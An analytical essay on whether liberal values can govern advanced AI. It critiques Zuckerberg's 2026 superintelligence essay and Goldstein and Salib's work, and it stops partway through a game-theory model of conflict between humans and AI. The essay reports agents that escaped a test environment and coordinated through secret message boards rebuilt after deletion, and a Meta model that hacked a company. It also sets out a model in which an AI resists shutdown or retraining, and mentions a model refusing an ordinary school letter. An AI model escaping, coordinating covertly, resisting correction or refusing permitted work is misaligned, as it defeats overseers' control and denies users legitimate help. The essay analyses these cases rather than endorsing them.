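# Can liberal values guide the governance of advanced AI?

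## Four liberal values and the claim that they should shape the AI future

On 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, named "liberty, open inquiry, free enterprise, and equal opportunity" as the right values for building a good future with AI. He did so in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on Meta's website about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. His main proposal is to put superintelligence in everyone's hands. He presents the four values as ones that brought humanity this far, but he does not define them.

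All four values belong to liberalism, the family of political views that protects individual freedom and equal standing through rights, markets, limited government and elections. Liberalism in this sense includes much of both the American left and the American right. People on both sides would endorse Zuckerberg's list but mean quite different things by some of its items.

At the end of 2026 superintelligence is still a forecast, but AI already writes software and takes part in research. Zuckerberg reports that Meta's engineers build apps in a fraction of the time they once needed, and that its researchers are generating new crystal structures for augmented-reality glasses. He expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years, and he treats self-improving AI as a practical problem for companies to plan around. Competitors copy each other's innovations within months. If Zuckerberg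 is even roughly right, companies will decide who may build, own and use these systems before most legislatures do.

### Liberty

The best-known liberal rule about freedom is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The rule covers both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion. Other people may argue or plead with a person for his own good, but they may not compel him.

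Mill held that harm to others can justify interference but does not always do so. Whoever wins a competitive examination leaves the losers worse off, but he thought society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. He also counted some failures to act as harm, so the law may compel a witness to testify. He applied the principle only to people "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". This excluded children and, notoriously, entire societies that he considered backward, for which he thought despotism legitimate. The exclusion shows that his argument for liberty assumes people who can reason with one another on roughly equal terms.

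Mill's principle is about what others do to a person, whereas republicanism, a tradition unrelated to the American party, is about what they could do. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the standard account of freedom as non-interference, which holds that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the usual counterexample of slaves with a kindly master, who may whip them whenever he likes but happens to leave them alone. The non-interference view implies that these slaves are fairly free and that one who learns to please the master becomes freer over time, which seems wrong.

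Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* treats freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody holds uncontrolled power over anybody else. Berlin compared a person's options to doors and wanted every door open, including those the person has no plan to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them at will. Republican theorists disagree about what it takes to control power. Some think that reliable, publicly known rules are enough, and others want the people subject to the power to share in directing it.

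Critics reply that non-domination is just non-interference with better guarantees. Republicans answer that a reliably kind master offers good guarantees and is still a master. I wouldn't call non-domination the whole of freedom, though, and most republicans wouldn't either. A community could regulate every detail of its members' lives under fixed public rules, leaving them with hardly any choices even though they have no master.

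The difference matters a good deal for AI. If a billion people ran their work and correspondence through an assistant that one company could alter or switch off, they would all depend on that company's goodwill, even if it never interfered with any of them. Zuckerberg objects to concentrated AI because trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has gone badly in the past. This is an objection to domination, and it applies to any supplier of such an assistant, including Meta. He accepts some of this. Meta is giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, though he still controls the company.

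### Open inquiry

Open inquiry is the freedom to ask, publish, test and dispute claims, so that people can find errors. Mill gave four reasons for hearing opinions that almost everyone thinks false. The opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it assumes they cannot be wrong. It may be mostly wrong but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, with little understanding of the reasons for it. Eventually they will forget what it means, too, and repeat words that have no effect on how they live.

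Mill took seriously the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be allowed to suppress doctrines they honestly believe to be dangerous. He answered that people are entitled to act on a belief because others have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it. A government that forbids criticism of a belief therefore destroys its own grounds for confidence in it. Mill did not extend this protection to incitement. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the law punish a man who shouted it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

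The philosopher of science Karl Popper built a theory on the correction of error. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argues that scientific objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and that no single unbiased mind could supply it (quoted in *Popper on scientific objectivity*, on the blog idiolect, 2016). A scientist may be certain that a theory is unassailable, but colleagues take that as a challenge and settle the matter with experiments that anyone with the training can repeat.

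Popper applied the idea to politics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he replaced the question of who should rule with the question of how institutions can stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. In his view, elections are justified because they can remove a government without bloodshed, even if the voters are not especially wise. He thought reform should change one institution at a time, so that when something goes wrong, people can tell which change caused it and adjust.

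The scientific half of this argument is too simple. The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that scientists rarely drop a major theory over one failed test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his example. Astronomers found Neptune where Newton's physics predicted it would be. If they had found nothing, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt in the way, and kept Newton's theory. Major theories fail slowly, as the research around them stalls. Error correction therefore needs many critics, repeatable tests and a fair amount of time, and it helps least with mistakes that spread fast or can't be undone.

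### Free enterprise

Free enterprise combines private property, voluntary contract and free entry. Property lets owners decide how to use what they own, whom to sell it to and whom to keep out. Contract lets people bind themselves to each other on terms they choose. Free entry lets anyone start a business and compete with existing firms. The Hoover Institution, in *The Many Restrictions Placed on Free Markets* (2021), blames government restrictions for holding back new small companies in America.

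Liberals have long put limits on these freedoms. Mill thought that people should generally keep their agreements, but he noted that the law does not enforce contracts that violate a third party's rights or contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery. He also did not base his case for free trade on the harm principle. He thought society may regulate selling to the public because it affects other people, and he opposed price controls only because he thought goods are cheaper and better when sellers are free and buyers can go elsewhere. He saw no objection in principle to rules against adulterated goods or dangerous workplaces.

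The economist Milton Friedman added a political reason. Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom* reproduces a text in which he treats competitive capitalism as necessary, though not sufficient, for political freedom because economic arrangements affect how concentrated power becomes. He did not trust business to defend the system. The Acton Institute's *Milton Friedman on business as an enemy of enterprise* quotes a 1977 speech in which he called his fellow intellectuals and business corporations the two greatest enemies of free enterprise in the United States. He complained that every company wants a tariff for itself while favouring freedom for everybody else.

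Mill's and Friedman's defences of leaving businesses alone, like Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices carry knowledge no planner has, depend on the effects of markets. Zuckerberg himself expects that a business with sole possession of superintelligence would outcompete all others. Buyers then could not go elsewhere and power would not disperse, so Mill's and Friedman's reasons would no longer support leaving that business alone. Someone who regards property as a natural right, whatever its effects, could still support doing so.

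### Equal opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity means that positions are open to all, with no legal or discriminatory barrier. A law that keeps women out of the army violates it. The literacy tests and "grandfather clauses" that kept Black Americans from voting also violated it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*.

The same entry describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams that shows how little this can achieve. A society's prestigious warrior class used to recruit only from the rich but now admits anyone who passes a test of strength. The poor are too badly fed to pass, so the warriors still come from the same rich families.

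John Rawls, the American political philosopher, therefore proposed a stronger principle, fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have "the same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin". The principle still allows talent and effort to affect how well people do. But class also shapes how much talent a child develops and how hard she thinks it worth trying, so it isn't obvious where legitimate advantage starts. The principle also doesn't determine by itself how much the positions people compete for should pay.

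AI tutoring is a simple case where these values conflict. Zuckerberg promises everyone an endlessly patient AI tutor, and points out that only children whose parents can pay get such help today. Meta would offer free versions of its tools and auction extra computing power to people who want more. Suppose a wealthy parent buys extra power, and the child's tutor then plans better lessons and catches mistakes that the free one misses. Under Mill's principle, society may not stop the parent, because the other children lose only in the way that people lose any honest competition. Formal equality is also preserved, since universities still admit whoever scores highest. But fair equality is violated, because two children of equal talent and willingness now have different prospects due to their parents' money.

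Liberals have argued for decades about the family without reaching agreement. Rawls noticed that equality of opportunity, taken by itself, tends to favour abolishing the family, which hardly anyone wants. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift would protect bedtime stories, because closeness between parent and child depends on things like that, but they see no such defence for expensive private schools. A premium AI tutor is much more like a private school than a bedtime story. How much access to one matters is partly an empirical question. If the free tutor is nearly as good, giving it to everyone would shrink the existing gap in opportunity, but if more computing power keeps improving the teaching, the gap could grow.

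### Three questions in one sentence

Zuckerberg's sentence runs together three questions, and the sections that follow test all three.

Someone can doubt that these are the right aims without holding any view about technology. They might, for example, put religious duty or equality of outcome above individual choice. Zuckerberg's appeal to history won't persuade them. He measures progress by prosperity, health and freedom, and a critic who disagrees with the aims may well disagree with that measure too.

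The institutions that serve these aims, such as courts, markets and elections, may work only among parties of roughly similar ability, so they might not survive very capable AI. Zuckerberg argues from history that people feared each earlier technology, and each time more of them ended up better off. But Popper distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can reverse when the conditions behind them change, as the Stanford entry on Popper explains. The gains Zuckerberg describes are a trend, and one condition behind it was that humans did the inventing, the governing and most of the skilled work. Zuckerberg himself writes that a self-improving AI on a fraction of the world's computing power could conceivably command more intelligence than everyone else combined. He proposes a balance of power in which people direct most computing power towards their own goals.

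Are liberal values definite enough to decide a concrete case, such as whether a company should release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify? The model could help a chemist design a medicine or a poison. Mill discussed a similar case, the sale of poisons. He opposed a ban because poisons have innocent uses, and he thought that requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would burden honest buyers too much. He accepted warning labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose.

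A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep such a register, but nobody can keep one for a file that strangers copy from each other. Without a register, the choice is between accepting some risk to third parties and restricting many harmless users, and the harm principle does not specify how much risk is too much. Zuckerberg wants companies to keep reducing chemical and biological risks in their models, but he would put the main controls on physical materials and change strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. An equally committed liberal who expects the first example to be a catastrophe would act before it happened, and could cite Mill, who held that the authorities need not wait for a crime to be committed before trying to prevent it.

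## The case for giving powerful AI to everyone

Zuckerberg defends wide access to AI mainly as a way to keep people safe. The essay that Meta published in August argues that people have different values and opposing interests, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some of them and could not be good to everyone. It adds that people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy. It concludes that the safest course is to give superintelligence to as many people and businesses as possible, so that no person, company, government or AI can overpower the rest.

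He put the first step more bluntly in a New York Times interview in July, calling it "literally impossible" to align one benevolent superintelligence with everyone at once (reported in Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). That is true if alignment means giving everyone what they want. But no government or court can do that either, and most liberals have looked for rules that people with different values can all live under rather than concluding that nobody should govern. A single AI system might follow such rules too, and it could serve interests that almost everyone shares, such as not dying in an epidemic. The first step does establish that engineering alone won't settle whose values an AI should follow when people disagree.

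Giving everyone an agent doesn't settle conflicts either. If two neighbours want the same strip of land, each can send a superintelligent agent to argue for it, and one will still lose. Without rules and a court to apply them, the neighbour with the better agent will probably win. This is a gap in Zuckerberg's second step, the claim that competing interests check each other "naturally". In a democracy, a judge can stop a president who commands an army because the constitution gives the judge that authority and officials respect it. Without such rules, powerful rivals may deter each other, but they sometimes go to war.

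### The lawyer, the security expert and the business

Zuckerberg supports the second step with three thought experiments, each comparing a world where only one party has superintelligence with a world where everyone has it.

Zuckerberg expects justice to be fairer and more efficient than it is today if everybody has a superintelligent lawyer, whereas a litigant who alone had one could win cases she deserved to lose. Equal AI lawyers would greatly help a tenant who wants her deposit back from a landlord with a good solicitor, and the landlord would lose only an advantage he had no right to. But two large companies that already hire the best lawyers in the country would gain no advantage over each other if both upgraded, and the court would have far more argument to read. So universal access can make verdicts follow the merits more closely where the sides are now unequal, but elsewhere the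 gains mostly cancel out. Even the tenant benefits only if the judge can tell which of two superhuman arguments is sound.

Computer security is different because when a defender fixes a flaw in a widely used program, the fix protects everyone who installs it. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, and if it does, universal access would leave nearly everyone safer. Until then, an attacker needs only one flaw, and a hospital may take months to update its machines. Zuckerberg seems to accept this, because on security he relies on an inequality that favours defenders. He writes that they must always have more resources than bad actors, and he wants to give the government a head start.

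He offers no matching thought experiment for biology, where one would be harder to construct. A million well-meaning users of a biology model do not offset the harm done by one user who releases a virus, and nobody can quickly make everyone resistant to it.

The business example is the best of the three. If every firm has superintelligence, their advantages over each other cancel out, but their customers still get cheaper and better products. Trade can leave both sides better off, unlike a lawsuit over a fixed sum. The exceptions are contests for things in fixed supply. For example, a thousand shops with equally clever marketing agents could all spend more to reach the top of a list of search results and still rank where they did before.

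All three examples compare monopoly with equality and leave out the options in between. Society could, for instance, let a number of regulated firms or professionals use the most dangerous capabilities. Or everyone could have some superintelligence while a few people have much more, which is closer to what Meta intends to sell.

### What Meta would build

Meta's plan centres on a personal agent, an AI that works around the clock on its user's health, money, career and relationships. Meta launched an early version, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it was at first open only to adults in the United States. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine that also holds the user's data, and Meta says it can fill out forms and negotiate for the user.

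Zuckerberg wants such agents to share their users' goals and values instead of Meta's, within legal and safety limits. He complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents, on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. The complaint is fair, since few liberals would want an AI company to decide what a school may write to parents based on the company's opinion of testing. But every safety limit also reflects somebody's values, and Zuckerberg doesn't explain how to tell a proper limit from what he calls "centralized dogma".

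He also promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user tells the agent. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) calls the new emphasis on privacy a major shift for a company built on extensive use of customer data. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has also promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising.

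Zuckerberg says the auction for computing power beyond the free tier will direct capacity to whatever people find most valuable, though how much people bid depends on their wealth as well as their need. Meta would also release some open-weight models. It released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, on the day the essay appeared, ending a pause in its open releases, according to Shimabukuro (2026).

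For security, Zuckerberg proposes that frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials and engineers on loan from the labs could use these checkpoints to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He prefers this to a fixed review period because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead.

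The Meta directors who approve the safety criteria would also review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg says that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker, though his control of the company limits how far its directors can check him.

The last commitment concerns AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg thinks any lab that refuses to devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind. He wants people to direct the "significant majority" of intelligence even then, and proposes to ensure this by reserving the significant majority of compute for their goals. But by his own numbers, a majority of compute would not guarantee a majority of intelligence. He supposes that a self-improving AI could get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. If people directed 90% of the world's compute at the old efficiency and the AI directed 10% at the new one, the AI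 would have about eleven times as much effective compute as people. To stay level with it, people would have to limit the AI to about 1% of the world's compute.

The commitment therefore works only if the improvements the AI finds reach everybody's agents almost immediately. Zuckerberg says that competitors copy innovations within months, but also that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable". Such a lead would be far more valuable if the AI were improving itself.

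### From trusted agents to solved alignment

Zuckerberg expects the alignment problem to be solved as personal agents spread. He argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising superintelligent agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". At one point he says this follows by definition.

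Wide adoption shows that AI agents serve their users only if people can tell when an agent is working against them. A user can see whether an agent booked the right flight, but she can't easily see whether it skipped a cheaper one because an airline had paid for the sale. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* raises this worry about free assistants that depend on advertising. Meta's own history also gives reason to doubt that adoption is proof. Billions of people use its products, yet in August it agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement of claims that it had built Facebook and Instagram to hook children, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. The settlement doesn't prove the claims, but Meta can't refute them by pointing to how many people use its products.

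People also learn little from everyday use about how an agent will behave in rare situations. An agent might handle a family's shopping perfectly for a year without the family learning what it would do given a chance to escape its restrictions. Even an agent that is aligned with its user can harm other people, for example by helping that user commit fraud.

Billions of satisfied customers of personal agents would also teach a lab almost nothing about the AI that Zuckerberg himself worries about most, a self-improving system inside the lab. He writes that any AI engaged in self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals.

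Zuckerberg gave a partial reply in September, arguing that labs have a strong incentive to make models more aligned because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that legal liability adds to this incentive. He pointed out that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to improve its safety, and he called for a larger and more diverse set of outside evaluators. These pressures are real, and a billion users will find faults that a lab's own testers miss. But they support only the weaker claim that wide use tends to improve alignment in the ways users notice. If wide use were enough to ensure alignment, the outside evaluators he calls for would be unnecessary.

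### What OpenAI adds to access

OpenAI shares Zuckerberg's aim. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, writes in *Our principles* (2026) that power will either be held by a few companies through superintelligence or be spread among people, and that the second is much better. His first principle, democratization, includes giving everyone access to AI, but also making key decisions about AI through democratic processes rather than leaving them to the labs alone.

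Access can't replace those decisions, because some choices are collective. Zuckerberg presents Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, as a model for dealing with local communities and says that the extra tax revenue paid for $50,000 bonuses for teachers. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, draws on New York Times reporting to describe a deal that involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, with no public meeting before state officials unveiled it. Even a very capable personal agent would not have given a resident more say in that deal.

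Altman doesn't say which decisions count as key or who would vote on them. He can imagine periods when OpenAI trades some empowerment for more resilience, and he expects that labs and governments will sometimes have to solve serious alignment problems before going further.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown. Altman supported it, but Zuckerberg answered that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

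### Access to a system and power over it

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agrees with Zuckerberg's goal but rejects most of his plan. In a response that Shimabukuro quotes, Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among the users of a system from a balance of power over the system. He compares running everyone's superintelligence on Meta's infrastructure, under Meta's licences, to "home ownership in a company town", because Meta would give people access but keep power over the system.

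This is the republican worry about the doorkeeper, applied to a product. The private mode doesn't remove it, because encryption can stop Meta from reading a conversation, but Meta could still alter the agent, raise its price or close the account. Open weights protect users more, since anyone who has downloaded Muse Glimmer can keep running it whatever Meta decides later.

A model that fits on a personal computer is unlikely to be the most powerful available. Bigger models need data centres, and Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, notes that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, argues that under Zuckerberg's plan these companies would still decide who gets to use it. Her remedies include duties to serve customers without discrimination, like those the law has long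 placed on utilities. She also wants new data centres to set aside some capacity for schools, local governments and nonprofits, and owners to disclose who gets their compute and on what terms.

Zuckerberg's defenders can reply that people benefit from electricity without owning a power station. Access changes what a person can do, and a user who dislikes Meta's agent can go to a competitor. Zuckerberg wants several frontier labs whose models have different values. How well this answers Goertzel depends on how easily people can switch agents. An agent that has managed someone's health and finances for five years will be hard to replace unless the user can move its records to a new one. The electricity comparison also supports Goodman's case. Governments regulate power companies because customers can't generate their own power.

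### Meta's interest in the argument

Newton points out that Zuckerberg's proposals suit Meta's business. Faster approval of data centres would help it sell computing power, and export controls on chips hold back its Chinese rivals. Looser rules on training data would help it in lawsuits over the works it trained on. Legal protection for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, would let it learn from the leading labs. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick adds that Zuckerberg began warning about concentrated power at about the time Meta lost that power.

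They may both be right about Zuckerberg's motives, but whether competing agents restrain each other doesn't depend on who profits from it. Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg about decentralisation and open models, as does Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked against Meta's business model. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, but his objections still need an answer.

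Meta's self-interest matters much more when judging Zuckerberg's promises than when judging his arguments. Anyone can check whether his conclusion follows from his premises, but users can't check that Meta is unable to read their private conversations or that it reserves most of its compute for them. Those commitments need outside audits or legal force. Meta's incentives may also be changing. Yank-Jacobs reports that Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October, ranks among the most capable models. If Zuckerberg supported openness only because Meta was behind, he now has less reason to support it.

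### Whether people can control AI at all

Newton's more serious objection is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds AI, when the first problem is whether its holders can control it. In July OpenAI revealed that hundreds of its agents had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated a website, as Kitson reports. Ella Markianos, Newton's colleague at Platformer, adds that the agents coordinated through secret message boards, which they rebuilt after OpenAI deleted them. Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

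These incidents cast doubt on the idea that agents would keep each other in check. In OpenAI's test, the agents worked together to get around their restrictions. They weren't serving rival users, so the incident doesn't prove that personal agents would do the same. But a billion agents built on one model would share its flaws, so they would provide far fewer than a billion independent checks. Newton also objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would deal with a harm that society can't learn to handle by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic.

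Zuckerberg has a good answer to part of this. He thinks the most dangerous course is for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, where no other system can check them. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so withholding the model from the public would not have prevented the escape. Anyone who wants to restrict access must also say who will have it and who will oversee those people. Zuckerberg also wants labs to monitor the goals of self-improving AI closely and to coordinate if they see harmful behaviour.

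That is a strong case against secrecy and monopoly, but it doesn't show that releasing a model is safe. An agent that won't reliably obey its user adds nothing to the user's power, so people need control over their agents before a balance of power between those agents can protect them. Zuckerberg accepts a version of this when he says that billions of people will adopt agents only once labs have solved alignment. He expects customers, lawsuits and competitors to make the labs solve it in time. His critics want someone to have the authority to make a lab wait if it hasn't solved alignment.

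## The case for keeping markets and democracy and adapting them

Two neighbours with equally capable AI agents still need a court to settle their dispute, and someone needs the authority to stop a lab that won't stop voluntarily. Liberal societies already have courts and legislatures for this. The fullest academic case for relying on them is *Liberalism Forever* (2026), by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions we have, even for a far future with transformative AI, explosive industrial growth and settlements in space.

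They take the standard arguments for markets and for democracy, identify the conditions each one needs, and ask whether AI or the other changes would remove those conditions. If a condition fails, they ask whether an ordinary liberal remedy, such as a tax or an antitrust suit, could repair the damage. They don't describe an ideal future, because reasonable people disagree about what one would contain. They accept that markets and democracy may need radical updating, partly because AI systems may become buyers, sellers and voters.

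This method helps locate disagreements, because anyone who thinks AI will make markets obsolete has to name the condition that AI removes. But checking the arguments one at a time can miss an assumption they all share, that powerful people obey courts and leave office when they lose elections.

### Could an AI planner replace prices?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them use it without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and canneries buy less of it even if their managers don't know the mine has closed.

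According to Goldstein and Salib, prices combine information from many people and also draw out information that people could not have written down. A commuter may not know what an extra half-hour at home is worth to her until she must choose between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. Hayek later suggested that competition creates some of this information, in which case the half-hour had no fixed value to her before she chose.

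Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could combine information well without a market, but they doubt that it could get people to reveal that information. I think this doubt is less well founded than they suggest. A personal AI agent that manages a woman's money, health and calendar might predict her choice of flat better than she can. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Goldstein and Salib discussed whether the case for markets still holds once AI can read preferences directly. AI might also fix a simpler problem with central planning. Soviet factory managers hid how much they could produce so that planners would set them easy targets, whereas AI managers could be built to report honestly.

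A planner would still have trouble finding out what consumers want. The agent learned to predict the commuter's choices by watching her make real ones, so a planner who abolished those choices would be relying on increasingly outdated data. If the planner gave the nearby flats to whoever seemed to hate commuting most, people would also have their agents exaggerate how much they hate it. Prices discourage this because a person who wants the flat has to give up something else for it. A planner could give everyone an equal budget of points to spend, but then the points needed for each flat would be its price.

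A planner that knew everyone's preferences well enough to plan an economy would have to watch everyone closely, and whoever controlled it could use that knowledge against them. So although better AI weakens the objection that planners know too little, it strengthens the older liberal objection that they would have too much power.

### The two welfare theorems

An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, competitive markets reach such an allocation under certain conditions:

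- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- Everything people care about has a market, so deals don't impose unpriced costs on outsiders.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

The second theorem is that a government can reach any Pareto efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. This needs stronger conditions than the first theorem. The transfers must be lump sums that don't depend on what anybody does, because a tax on work changes how much people work. Unit costs also mustn't keep falling as a firm grows, and people must, roughly, prefer mixtures of goods to extremes.

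Goldstein and Salib infer that even a superintelligent planner could not improve on a market free of market failures, except by having lower running costs. That is correct, but a planner with perfect information and good intentions could choose the same allocation that the market would reach, so the theorems give no reason to prefer one over the other. Goldstein and Salib's better reply is that nobody should make policy on the assumption of a perfect AI overlord.

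The AI industry also fits the conditions badly. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while running one more copy is cheap, so a company that charged only the cost of running that copy would never recover what it spent on training. Such industries tend to end up with a few large firms that can set prices. Goldstein and Salib themselves treat market failure as the crucial question for the long-term future of markets.

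### Monopoly, spillovers and the cost of making a deal

Goldstein and Salib are not very worried about monopoly. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade tends to move resources to whoever can use them best, and an owner who holds out for a higher price encourages others to invent substitutes. If that isn't enough, governments can break a company up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib would even let the first arrivals in space keep what they claim, provided the property rights were clear and the holdings were moderate in size.

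AI differs from oil because a company with the best AI might also have the best inventor, and could develop substitutes for its own product before its competitors do. Refining most of America's oil did not make Rockefeller any better at inventing alternatives to it. Limiting the AI company's power would then depend mostly on antitrust law, which only works if the government can still make the company obey.

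They rely on the economist Ronald Coase for their account of externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who had no part in a decision. Suppose a factory's smoke costs a neighbouring laundry $500 a week and a filter would cost $300. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry will pay it between $300 and $500 to install one. The factory installs the filter either way, but the law determines who pays.

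This depends on bargaining being cheap. If the same smoke cost a thousand households 50 cents each, they would still be $200 better off in total with the filter, but organising them would cost far more than that. Goldstein and Salib expect such expenses, which economists call transaction costs, to fall because AI can process information, check quality, detect fraud and monitor whether people keep their promises. AI agents acting for the households might agree on the filter overnight. If bargaining still failed, AI could measure the harm more accurately and help governments set a tax on it.

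That is plausible for smoke, though a household could still pretend not to mind it and let the others pay. But nobody can bargain with a person who secretly plans to release a virus, and the victims could never collect adequate compensation. Goldstein and Salib respond to worries about very large externalities by arguing that harms are almost always local, like car crashes, whereas scientific discoveries can benefit everyone. Pandemics and greenhouse gases are exceptions, and an AI-designed pathogen could be a worse one.

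Cheaper deals could also weaken the state. In an episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* (2026), the economist Sam Hammond discusses how collapsing transaction costs could push towards privatising the nation-state. A rich district that could easily contract for its own police and courts would have less reason to pay for everybody else's. Hammond also raises the problem that a flood of requests could overwhelm courts and regulators, like a denial-of-service attack on a website. If every consumer's AI agent could sue at almost no cost, courts would need far more capacity to keep enforcing the contracts that markets depend on.

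### What democracy can do without wise voters

Goldstein and Salib concede that one well-known argument for democracy will get weaker. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is more likely than not to identify the better of two options, and the voters judge independently, a majority will be right more often than a single voter. For example, 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time will produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. If technology makes individual predictions very accurate, voting adds little, because an AI that was right 99% of the time would be right more often than the majority of those 101 voters.

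AI also threatens the independence that the theorem requires. If all 101 voters follow the advice of one model, the majority will be right exactly as often as the model is.

Popper's argument from error correction requires less of voters, who only have to notice that things are going badly. The losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance. Goldstein and Salib think error correction will matter more in future, because there will be more uncertainty about policy and a dictator who lives for centuries could keep a bad policy in place that long.

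The ability to correct mistakes would become more valuable, but elections may no longer provide it. An economy that grows 3% a year is about 13% larger after a four-year term. At 30% a year, it nearly triples. Voters would be judging decisions made for a very different economy. Popper's case for changing one institution at a time also depends on having enough time to see what each change does. Legislatures and courts can act between elections and could use AI to work faster, but they can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

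Goldstein and Salib's argument from compromise is more convincing. Where people disagree about religion or morality, voting gives different groups some influence, legislatures let them negotiate explicit deals, and rights protect minorities from losing everything. A future with enhanced humans and many kinds of AI would probably contain more disagreement, and more powerful weapons would make fighting over it more destructive.

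This argument applies even if machines are wiser than voters. An AI that knew every fact still couldn't find a way for Catholics and atheists to share a school system without either side giving something up, so they would still want a procedure that both could accept. But people usually compromise because they can't be sure of winning outright, so a group whose AI could guarantee victory would have much less reason to bargain.

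### Giving AI a reason to cooperate

The hardest design problem for Goldstein and Salib is how to treat AI systems as economic and political actors. Markets can handle an AI that faithfully serves its user, because punishing the user for the AI's misconduct changes how the AI behaves. An AI with its own goals is harder to govern. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that such systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue for these rights on the grounds of human safety, so AI doesn't need to be conscious for the argument to hold.

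Under current law, AI is property. If an AI's goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it, and a capable AI will want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while an AI attack means anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side would try to disable the other permanently, to avoid a counterattack. Each cell shows the payoff to humans first, then the payoff to the AI.

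| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is therefore better for humans whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 although both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other.

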